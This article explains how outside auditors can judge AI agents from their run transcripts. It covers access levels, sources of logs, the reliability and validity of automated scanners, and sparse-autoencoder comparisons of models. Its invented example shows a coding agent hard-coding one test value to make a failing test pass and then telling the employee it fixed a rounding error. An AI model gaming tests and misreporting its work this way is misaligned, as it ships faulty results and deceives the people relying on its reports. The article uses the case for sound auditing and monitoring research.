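# Auditing AI agents from their transcripts, without access to the model's weights

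## What an outside auditor can see of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps by calling tools to do things like run code, edit files or browse the web, and the results influence its next step. Companies now give agents work that lasts for hours or days. Customers, insurers and regulators want to know how the agents behave, and one way to find out is an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a methodical examination of an organisation's activities, records and claims by someone qualified. Its purpose is to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. A third-party auditor is one from outside the company that developed the model.

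Outsiders can seldom examine the model itself. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Outsiders can often get a transcript, which is the log of an agent's run, with its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. Transcripts are detailed, but they are awkward evidence because the agent being audited wrote much of the text.

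### What a transcript contains

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, a loop of execution, and outputs. A small invented run makes this concrete. An employee asks a company's coding agent to repair a failing test in the program that computes invoices (a test is a short piece of code that checks the program's answer). The log might hold these entries:

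1. Standing instructions, which the company wrote. The agent may run commands and edit files in a copy of the code, but must not touch the tests.
2. The employee's request to find out why one invoice test fails, and to fix the cause.
3. A passage of reasoning, or chain of thought: text that the model produces before it acts. Here it is a plan to run the test and look at the error.
4. A tool call, which consists of the name of a tool (the command line) and its arguments (the command that runs the test).
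5. The tool's result. The program computed a total of 107.09 where the test expects 107.10. Ordinary software wrote this entry, not the model.
6. More reasoning. The program rounds amounts in several places, and tracing the error could take a long time. A special rule for the order number in the test would also make the test pass.
7. A tool call that edits the invoice program. The new lines return 107.10 whenever that one order number comes up.
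8. The results of the edit and of a second test run, in which every test passes.
9. A closing message to the employee: the agent has corrected a rounding error and all tests now pass.
10. Metadata, such as times, the model's name and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the run was part of an evaluation, the grader's verdict belongs here too, and it is a pass.

The program still produces wrong invoices, which an auditor could tell from the edit but not from the closing message and the verdict. The reasoning just before the edit also makes an innocent mistake hard to believe. Kirgis and colleagues list hard-coded answers among the shortcuts that inflate agents' scores, and they consider the reasoning especially important because it often reveals an agent's intent before the agent acts on it. If the reasoning is missing from the transcript, an auditor can still examine the edit,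 but an auditor without the tool calls is left with a plausible report of a repair.

Real logs have the same parts, but many more of them. The UK AI Security Institute's case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* concerns an agent with five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and one for submitting an answer. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right answer, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), or used 2.5 million tokens. Software has to lay all this out for a reader. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an experiment with automated auditors, shows each message as a block labelled with the writer's role, marks the reasoning separately, and shows each tool call with its arguments.

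Even a full log records only the commands and whatever the tools printed, not the state of the machine, so a command that deletes files without printing anything leaves an empty result. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, because some instructions come from the test, some from the model's provider, and some from the scaffold, which is the software that wraps a model in prompts, tools and a loop. The log also omits any reasoning that the model didn't write out.

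### Kinds of access

The usual way to describe an auditor's position is by how much of the system the auditor can reach. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send the system inputs of the auditor's own design and study the outputs.
- White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training has set), its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights or the input would alter the output). The auditor can also train the model further.
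- Grey-box access covers the ground in between, for example the probability that the model gave to each word it might have written.
- Outside-the-box access is access to information about how people built, tested and deployed the system: code, documentation, training data, details of deployment, findings from the developer's own evaluations.

White-box access to a model does not include outside-the-box access, which covers information such as the training data, the developer's methods and how the model is deployed. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor who has only the weights cannot evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. An auditor can also have outside-the-box access without access to the model, and this matters for transcripts. An auditor who gives an agent a task and keeps the log needs only black-box access. The log of a customer's run, stored on the developer's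 servers, looks much the same, but it is information about deployment and so arguably counts as outside-the-box. An outsider could therefore read millions of transcripts without ever using the model. People disagree about whether that is enough for a serious audit.

### Three routes to a transcript

Auditors are most independent when they run their own tests through the public interface that paying customers use. They choose the tasks and tools, and they keep the whole log. However, they miss anything they did not think to test, the behaviour of real users, and any model that the developer uses only internally. The models may also be able to tell that they are being tested. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, whose error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark".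 Researchers noticed only later that this gave the models a clue that they were being tested.

A public interface also hides much of the reasoning. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes internal reasoning tokens that the company's models use before they respond. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they see it only if they ask for it. In the invented run, an outside tester might therefore see the sentence about the special rule only in paraphrase, or not at all.

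Developers can fill these gaps if they choose to. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also told the evaluators how they used and monitored AI internally. But any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information, and each could redact or anonymise information about itself. Access after an incident can be narrower still. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions.

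An auditor who relies on a developer's logs also has to trust that the developer hasn't left anything out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the integrity of records from their completeness. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a log since its keeper signed it, but the log will pass the same check if the keeper deleted entries before signing. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs an independent record to compare the log with, such as one kept by the system the agent acted on.

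Finally, auditors can collect material that other people, and the agents themselves, have made public. Several leaderboards for coding agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs alongside scores. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, published a dataset of transcripts from 11 evaluations. Auditors can also read conversations that users share, and the code and posts that agents leave on public sites. Nobody needs permission to read these, but they are a poor sample. People share the runs that amused or alarmed them, so auditors can't tell how many dull runs there were for each striking one. Often only the agent's final product is public, without the instructions or reasoning.

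Goyal and colleagues mention that developers may withhold logs to protect trade secrets and personal information, and to prevent distillation, which means training a cheaper model to copy a better one from its outputs. Kirgis and colleagues add the risk of contamination, since later models may train on a test's answers once its logs are public. They propose anonymising the logs and opening them only to independent evaluators under agreed terms.

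These obstacles are greater for transcripts from a training run. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A competitor could learn much of the training method from the logs of those attempts, which contain the tasks, the scoring and the raw reasoning. Outsiders can't recreate the logs through a public interface, because the half-trained versions of the model that produced them were never released. The people who study such logs therefore tend to work at the developer. For example, *Monitoring monitorability*, which examines how well one model can oversee another by reading its reasoning, comes from OpenAI. An outsider who wants to study a training run has to train a model or find a developer willing to share the records.

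### Why software does the reading

An auditor who has the transcripts usually has too many to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers tests of agents built on nine models, using 71 hacking exercises. The tests produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. Single runs have since grown much longer. Mohl and colleagues estimate that some evaluations require 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, or two and a half years of full-time work. That is probably too high, since such counts often include text that the model processes again at every step, but a tenth of it would still be three months for one task. The leaderboard of Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs, allows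 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and one earlier run lasted 19 days.

People can still read a sample of transcripts, and Dubois and colleagues insist that they should, but a small sample is likely to miss rare behavior. If an agent games its tests in one run out of a thousand, a person who reads fifty transcripts at random has about a 5% chance of finding even one case. Evaluators looking for cheating at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it infeasible to review every transcript by hand and used language models to help.

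Software can read text at this scale in several ways:

- A language model can label each transcript according to written rules, for instance by answering whether the agent wrote code that works only for the test. An automated check of this kind is called a scanner, as is a simpler one that searches for fixed words.
- An embedding model can turn each text into a long list of numbers, a dense embedding, such that similar texts end up close together. The invented run might land near other runs with hard-coded answers, even if nobody had thought to look for them, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning.
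- A reader model, which is a separate model whose internals the auditor can inspect, can process the transcript while a second, smaller network (a sparse autoencoder) rewrites its activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature usually has a short verbal label, such as "asks a clarifying question".

None of these needs the weights of the audited model. The sparse features come from the internals of the model reading the text, so they reflect how that model represents the text, not the internals of the agent that wrote it.

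### Auditing and live monitoring

An auditor and a live monitor may run the same scanner over the same kind of text, but for different purposes. Auditing means judging a model or a claim, usually after the fact, while live monitoring means catching an act as it happens. The auditor of the invoice agent could spend a month on old runs, read the doubtful ones twice, and conclude that the agent hard-codes answers in some percentage of its repairs. A monitor would have to flag the edit to the invoice program before the company started sending bills with it, and would need a live feed of the agent's log, which outsiders rarely have. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors, in training and evaluation as well as deployment.

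Different errors also matter for the two jobs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, the scanner should above all avoid misses, because people can check the few alarms by hand. An estimate of how often something happens is more sensitive to error, because false alarms and misses both distort it. Brundage and colleagues note that even a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes. They want auditors to combine periodic examinations with reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring.

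Either job requires deciding in advance what would count as a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that a claim about an agent can be audited only if the policy, the scope, the records (and who writes them) and the rule for deciding are fixed before the check, and the auditor can obtain the records. "The agent repairs code honestly" fails this test. "In last month's runs, the agent made no edit that applies only to an order number found in a test" comes much closer to passing, and a scanner could check it.

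It is not yet clear whether an outsider who has only an agent's transcripts, and software to scan them, can judge or monitor the agent reliably. The software's labels would have to be much the same when someone else repeats the work, and they would have to capture what the agent did, which may differ from how its transcript reads.

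## The tests content analysis sets for any coding of text

Social scientists faced both of these problems long before language models existed. Content analysis is the systematic labelling of texts, such as news articles, speeches and interviews, to learn something about the world that produced them. Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook *Content Analysis* is a standard reference, wrote in *Validity in Content Analysis* (1980) that the method grew out of journalists' debates about the quality of the mass media. Analysts write a codebook, a set of rules for labelling passages, and coders apply it to the texts. They call labels reliable if they are repeatable, and valid if they capture the right thing.

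A scanner is a coder in this sense, and its prompt is its codebook. For the invoice agent described earlier, the codebook might define hard-coding as adding code that gives the right result only for values found in a test. It also has to specify whether the coder labels whole runs, messages or single edits, because two coders can agree that a run contains hard-coding and still disagree about where it happens.

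### Three kinds of reliability

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note for users of a text-coding program, distinguishes three kinds of reliability:

- Stability means that the same coder gives the same texts the same labels on another occasion. An auditor can test it by running one scanner twice over the same hundred transcripts. A scanner that relies on a commercial model might fail this test if the provider updates the model between the two runs.
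- Replicability, or reproducibility, means that different coders who work independently from the same written instructions arrive at the same labels. A second auditor would take the codebook, and nothing else, and label the transcripts by hand or with another model.
- Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. If researchers had planted hard-coded repairs in twenty of the runs, an auditor could count how many of them the scanner found.

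Replicability is stronger evidence than stability, because both one coder's lapses and differences between coders reduce it. Accuracy is stronger still, but an analyst who already had the right labels for all the texts would have no reason to code them. Krippendorff therefore recommends replicability as the usual measure. Auditors of agents can sometimes check accuracy, because some questions about a run have answers outside the text. For example, anyone who has the repaired invoice program can run it on other orders and see whether the totals are right.

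Agreement between coders is good evidence only if they work independently. According to Krippendorff, coders should not discuss the task, should know only what the written instructions tell them, and should be easy to replace with other people of similar ability. Choosing close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, or letting coders settle their doubts by consensus, raises agreement without making the labels more replicable. Software can have the same problems. Two models from one developer, or two trained on each other's outputs, are less independent than unrelated models. And an auditor who rewords a scanner's prompt until its labels match the auditor's own, then reports the agreement on those same transcripts, has in effect given the coder undocumented training.

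Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, also say that the texts should be independent of each other and that those in the reliability test should be a random sample, or close to one, of everything the analyst wants to describe. Transcripts of twenty attempts by one agent at the same task hardly count as independent.

### Agreement about rare behaviour

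The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that two coders label the same way. Hayes and Krippendorff call it "flawed in nearly all important respects". It has no meaningful zero, for one thing: if one label is very common, coders who pay no attention to the texts will still agree about most of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

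The expected disagreement is how often two labels would differ if all the labels were paired at random, without regard to the texts. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and it can fall below 0 (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). It works for any number of coders and categories, even when some labels are missing.

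ATLAS.ti's documentation page *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives the customary cut-offs from the 2019 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. In most cases, analysts can treat data as reliable if alpha is at least 0.80, and they should not accept data with an alpha below 0.667. They should be stricter if the result could put someone's life at risk. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that the data must come tolerably close to perfect reliability, which is a much harder test than beating chance.

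Now suppose two coders each read the same 100 transcripts and look for hard-coding. Each flags five runs, and three of these are the same:

| | Second coder flags | Second coder does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First coder flags | 3 | 2 |
| First coder does not flag | 2 | 93 |

The coders agree on 96 of 100 transcripts, so the raw agreement is 96% and the observed disagreement is 0.04. Together they assigned 200 labels, of which 10 are flags and 190 are not. The chance that two of these labels drawn at random would differ is 2 × (10/200) × (190/199), or about 0.0955. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.0955, or about 0.58, which is below even the lower cut-off.

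If hard-coding were common, the same raw agreement would give a much higher alpha. If each coder flagged 50 runs and they shared 48 of them, they would still agree on 96 transcripts, but alpha would be 0.92. A broken scanner that never flags anything, compared with a person who flags five runs, would have a raw agreement of 95% and an alpha of −0.02.

I think most auditors would agree that the low score in the first example is fair after looking at the seven transcripts that at least one coder flagged.

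The coders agreed on only three of them. Their agreement about 93 uneventful runs is little evidence that they would recognise hard-coding the same way.

Alpha is also unstable with so few flags. It would have been 0.71 if the second coder had flagged one more of the first coder's runs, and 0.42 if the second coder had missed one of the three shared runs. Real data can show the same gap between raw agreement and alpha. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people label 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45.

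When a behaviour is rare, analysts can collect more cases. If 5% of runs contain hard-coding, a random sample of 1,000 should include about 50 such cases. This becomes impractical for much rarer behaviour, which a small random sample will usually miss altogether. If neither coder flags anything, the expected disagreement is zero and alpha is undefined. Auditors can instead add transcripts that a scanner or keyword search has picked out. Alpha then measures agreement on this enriched sample, and auditors have to weight the results and correct for the scanner's errors before estimating how common the behaviour is.

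It also helps to calculate a confidence interval for alpha, which Hayes and Krippendorff do by bootstrapping. They draw pairs of labels at random from the existing data, recompute alpha, and repeat this thousands of times. In their example, five coders rated how competitive 40 newspaper articles made a political challenger look. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 95% chance of being below 0.80 and about a 1% chance of being below 0.70.

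Some researchers prefer a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for unbalanced categories because it drops less sharply when one label is rare. AC1 is 0.96 for the two coders above, but it is 0.95 for the broken scanner that never flags anything, so it is a poor choice when the rare label is the one that matters. Publishing the whole table of agreements and disagreements is more useful, because other people can then calculate any coefficient they prefer.

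### Kinds of validity

A scanner could pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Riffe, Lacy and colleagues, in *Validity*, describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Content analysts distinguish several kinds of validity, and each applies to a scanner that looks for cheating on coding tasks:

- Face validity: the measure looks sensible. Flagging code that works for only one order number does, whereas flagging an apologetic tone does not.
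- Content validity: the measure covers the whole of the concept. Agents can also cheat by deleting a test, altering the grader or finding the answer online, so a scanner for hard-coding alone covers only part of cheating.
- Criterion validity: the labels match some independent measure of the same thing. An auditor could run each repaired program on fresh invoices and check whether the flagged repairs are the ones that fail.
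- Predictive validity: this is criterion validity with a later outcome. If an agent has many flagged runs in testing, its customers should find more wrong invoices in the following months.
- Construct validity: the labels relate to other things as the theory behind the concept implies. Cheating should be more common on tasks that nobody can solve honestly, and the label should not merely track the length of the run.

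A coding rule can fail to capture the concept it was meant to measure. An auditor may start from a broad idea such as cheating, narrow it to "getting a pass by means that the task's author would reject", and then write a rule about values that appear in tests. Nakamura and colleagues note a tension between reliability and validity. Counting a keyword is perfectly repeatable but usually loses much of the concept, while a holistic judgment stays closer to the concept but depends more on the individual reader. A search for the word "hard-code" would give the same result every time, but it would miss every agent that hard-codes an answer without using the word.

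Language models can be just as consistent in their mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 configurations of 20 models on 150 synthetic interviews in which refugees described needs that aid had not met. Coders chose the main need in each interview from nine categories. Two experienced people disagreed on 5.3% of the interviews, slightly more than the 4% in the worked example, but their alpha was 0.94 because the labels were spread over many categories. A lead researcher settled their disagreements, and the models were judged against the resulting labels. Thirty-two of the 46 configurations reached an alpha of 0.80 or more, and the best reached 0.92. These 32 configurations gave each interview the same label in all seven runs.

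Marston and colleagues examined 14 of the reliable models and found that they also shared weaknesses. None was strong at recognising needs that belonged under "other", and 13 had disproportionate trouble with physical safety. Six were weak at recognising discrimination. If a clinic turned someone away because of their identity, these models tended to label the need as medical treatment. Neither rerunning the models nor combining their labels by vote would reveal the mistake.

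If five models each mislabel 10% of transcripts and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all mislabel the same 10%, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time even though the models agree perfectly. An auditor who saw only the labels might think the second case is the better one. The weakness with "other" is especially worrying for audits, since an agent might cheat in a way the codebook's author didn't anticipate.

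These results come from fairly favourable conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, generated the interviews, and the organisation that ran the study offers AI coding in its own software. Settings also made a large difference, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha rising from 0.65 to 0.84 when its reasoning mode was on. An auditor with millions of transcripts will be tempted to turn reasoning off to save money, but can't assume that a score measured with it on will still hold.

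### Language models as coders

Nakamura and colleagues tested more directly whether models can replace people. They took one yes-or-no label from each of the 14 studies and had 13 models, three people and a group of 165 crowd workers apply the same codebooks. The three people were the researchers themselves, all PhD students in political science or public policy, and they deliberately did not train together or discuss difficult cases.

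All but the oldest model agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. In the seven studies where the people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the people averaged 0.28 and the models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers did worse than the models.

This result supports using models in place of untrained coders, but untrained coders set a low standard. The human coders' alpha exceeded 0.80 in only one of the 14 studies and was below 0.667 in eleven. By the customary cut-offs, most of these labels would be unusable, whether people or models produced them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have done better. They also reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles, without the detailed instructions that the original coders may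 have had.

For one study, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders then rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, although two of the weaker ones got worse. An auditor of coding agents may therefore gain more from deciding whether a special case that the customer asked for counts as hard-coding than from switching to a newer model.

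The models also tended to disagree with each other on the texts that divided the people. On a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (evenly split), disagreement in the more reliable studies averaged 0.075 when the people were unanimous and 0.25 when they were not. Auditors can use disagreement between models to decide which transcripts a person should read, but it will not help them find errors that all the models share.

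Auditors usually want labels in order to draw a conclusion, for instance that a new version of an agent hard-codes less often than the old one. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how often errors in the labels lead to a wrong conclusion. The title alludes to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups and compared the conclusions from the models' labels with those from human labels.

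The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for half with small ones. Missed effects were more common than false discoveries. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Baumann and colleagues found that deliberate manipulation was easy. By choosing among the models and a few rephrased prompts, they could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Yet the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. No phrasing is much better than the others on average, but for almost any hypothesis some combination of model and phrasing will produce the desired result. A developer that wanted to show an improvement in its agent could try several scanners and publish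 the results of one that found it. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the model and prompt before they see the results, and by reporting every combination they tried.

When the researchers used only 100 human labels, the rate of false discoveries was around 10%. It was 30–40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought false discoveries down to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even using only human labels is weak for rare behaviour, because 100 random transcripts might contain five cases or none.

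The 31% figure should not be applied directly to audits of agents, because it comes from social science texts and from models that are now well behind the best. Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer errors. But model performance accounted for only 8% of the explained variation, compared with 21% for task characteristics, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

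### Human labels as the standard

Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if it differs from the one that human labels support. The work of Nakamura and colleagues suggests an objection to this, which is that when a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. Some of the 31% could therefore be human errors or matters of interpretation. Nakamura and colleagues think treating human labels as the truth made sense for older methods, such as counting words from a dictionary. They cite Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart, whose 2013 article "Text as Data" argued that automated methods rest on useful but wrong models of language and can't replace careful reading. Language models follow written instructions much as people do, so it is now harder to justify assuming that the person is right.

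The objection is a good reason not to treat any single person's labels as correct, but a much weaker reason to let models check each other. Similar rates of agreement show that models and people behave alike on a set of texts, not that either group is right. The texts in these studies also differ from transcripts because the politicians and officials who produced them were not trying to influence a coder. An agent's closing message describes its own work and may be misleading. If it is, it could fool an inexperienced person as easily as a model.

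So auditors need a better standard than a quick human reading. For some labels they can get one from outside the text by running the code, comparing the transcript with the records of the system the agent acted on, or planting known cases. These checks can show whether a repair is hard-coded, but not whether the agent meant to deceive the employee. For questions like that, auditors have little to rely on except agreement among careful readers who know the subject and have a clear codebook.

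Some transcripts will remain ambiguous even then. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, counting all the ambiguous texts first as negative and then as positive. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 runs clearly contain hard-coding and another 30 could reasonably be coded either way. The rate is then between 4% and 7%, before any allowance for sampling error. If the next version of the agent has a range of 3% to 5%, the auditor can't conclude that it hard-codes less.

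### Five questions for each case

These standards lead to five questions about any study that draws conclusions from agents' transcripts:

1. What is the construct? This is the concept that the labels are meant to measure. A word like "cheating" or "deception" needs a definition that settles doubtful cases, and the conclusion should not go beyond that definition.
2. Who checked the labels? The check might come from people, from other models or from events outside the text. It matters whether the checkers worked independently of whoever built the scanner, and whether they had a stake in the result.
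3. Do the labels repeat? A scanner should give the same labels when it runs again, and another person or model with the same codebook should arrive at similar ones. For rare behaviour, raw agreement is not enough. If the study uses the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of labels, the question becomes whether a newly trained autoencoder would yield the same features.
4. How did the texts get into the sample? A random sample of all runs supports an estimate of how often something happens. A collection of striking cases, or of runs that a developer chose to release, does not.
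5. What could the text not show? Reasoning that the model never wrote down, actions that the log did not record and entries that someone removed are all invisible to a coder, however reliable.

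## Comparing models by their answers, using another model's features

A scanner finds only what its codebook describes, and an auditor comparing two models may not know in advance how they differ. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no codebook. They pass the models' answers through a reader model, draw tens of thousands of ready-made labels from its activations, and count which labels appear more often for one model than for the other.

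The approach grew out of HypotheSAEs, a method for finding hypotheses in text that Rajiv Movva and colleagues published in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the three steps of HypotheSAEs: a sparse autoencoder turns each document into a list of features, a statistical model selects the features that best predict some outcome, and a language model describes each selected feature in words. HypotheSAEs starts from one dense embedding per document, whereas Jiang and colleagues start from a language model's activations on every token. They also look for patterns when there is no outcome to predict.

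### How a text becomes a list of features

As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each token. Call the list at one layer x. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a longer list, a, in which most entries are zero:

a = σ(E x + b)

Each row of the matrix E is a pattern, and multiplying it by x gives a score for how well x matches that pattern. The numbers in b shift the scores, and the function σ typically sets negative scores to zero. A second formula then rebuilds an approximation of the original list:

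x̂ = D a + c

Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, so x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant, c. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, in the version that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The squared term measures how badly the network rebuilds x. The other term adds a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. Both approaches make the network represent each token with few features, and as a result many features come to fire on one recognisable kind of text, without anyone specifying the kinds in advance.

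Each feature starts without a label, so a language model compares ten phrases on which the feature fires with ten on which it doesn't, and writes a short description of the difference. Jiang and colleagues mostly reused labels from Goodfire, the company that trained their autoencoder. The autoencoder has 65,536 features and was trained on a large collection of chat conversations. It works on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

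Each token in a document has its own list of features. Jiang and colleagues keep each feature's highest value across the document, which gives one vector per document. A feature that fires strongly on a single word therefore counts as much as one that fires just as strongly throughout.

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on the model they want to understand. Here, Llama only processes the text, which another model such as Grok-4 or GPT-5 may have written. The same Llama features can therefore represent answers from any number of models, including those whose weights the auditor can't access.

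### A small example

Suppose models A and B each answer the same four prompts, and the reader has only four features. In A's first answer, "asks a clarifying question" reaches 4.1 on one word, "offers more help" reaches 2.7 on another, and the other two features never fire. The vector for this answer is (4.1, 2.7, 0, 0). To compare frequencies, it is enough to record whether each feature fired at all:

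| Answer | Asks a clarifying question | Offers more help | Uses a table | Apologises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Clarifying questions appear in 75% of A's answers and 25% of B's, a difference of 50 percentage points. Offers of help differ by the same amount, while tables and apologies are equally common in both. With more than two models, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency among the others, so a feature counts as distinctive of one model only if it appears less often in every other model's answers.

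The same table can also show which features occur together. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) ÷ (P(i) × P(j))] ÷ [−log P(i, j)]

P(i) is the share of documents in which feature i fires, and P(i, j) is the share in which both features fire. NPMI is 1 if two features always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. In the example, clarifying questions and offers of help each appear in four of the eight answers and appear together in three, so their NPMI is log(0.375 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (−log 0.375), or about 0.41.

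Many pairs with a high NPMI are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues look for high-scoring pairs whose labels have little similarity in meaning.

### Tests with known answers

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres, and ordinary chat answers with versions rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 then rated how closely the labels of the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. The features had no clear advantage on these easy comparisons, since GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78 when the researchers gave it both sets of texts and asked for the main difference.

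The features did better at finding planted correlations. The researchers hid ten generated texts among 990 from the Pile, a large collection of training text. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball in slang, and some argued for conservative economics in an academic tone. The feature pairs recovered all the combinations. A language model that received the same texts in ten shuffled orders found the combinations only some of the time.

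A larger test with 10,000 texts gave similar results. When planted texts made up 1% of the total, the language model detected the baseball slang in all ten batches of 1,000 but the Croatian emojis in only one.

This comparison somewhat favours the features, because the language model could name at most ten correlations per batch, while the features produced a much longer list of pairs. Jiang and colleagues picked out the relevant pairs with keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji". An auditor who didn't know about the emojis would have to read the list and recognise that the pair mattered.

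### Grok-4 and nine other models

For real comparisons, Jiang and colleagues take the 200 features with the largest differences and have a language model relabel them from new examples and merge them into at most ten hypotheses. A language model then acts as a scanner, judging whether each answer has each hypothesised property. The published differences come from these judgments, and the features are used only to choose which properties to scan for.

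The researchers compared answers to 1,000 chat prompts from xAI's Grok-4 with answers from nine other leading models. Grok-4 ended with an offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came next. It also asked for more context 46 points more often. One riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before, and offered to reconsider if the user explained.

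Two baselines, in which a language model compared the answers directly, gave similar results. One also found the 46-point difference in invitations to continue, and both found that Grok-4 was more alert to ambiguity, by about 18 points. This agreement makes the finding about Grok-4 more credible, although all the methods relied on the same kind of judge. It also means that an auditor could have reached that finding without a sparse autoencoder. In comparisons of many models, a larger share of the feature-based hypotheses than of the baseline ones was confirmed when checked, but the shares were similar when only two models or prompts were compared.

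*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the result in its plain-language summary as "more caution around ambiguous queries". That interpretation is less well supported than the count, because closing with "let me know" could reflect either caution or a habit of style.

Small differences are less reliable. Jiang and colleagues accept a hypothesis if the judge finds a difference of more than 1 percentage point. If 20% of answers from each of two models had some property, the difference between independent samples of 1,000 answers would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported tendency towards sarcastic agreement, a difference of 1.2 points, could easily be noise.

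The researchers also checked each hypothesis on the same answers that had suggested it, and a search through 60,000 features will find some differences by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for pairing this kind of search with formal statistical tests. An auditor could use half of the prompts to find hypotheses and the other half to test them.

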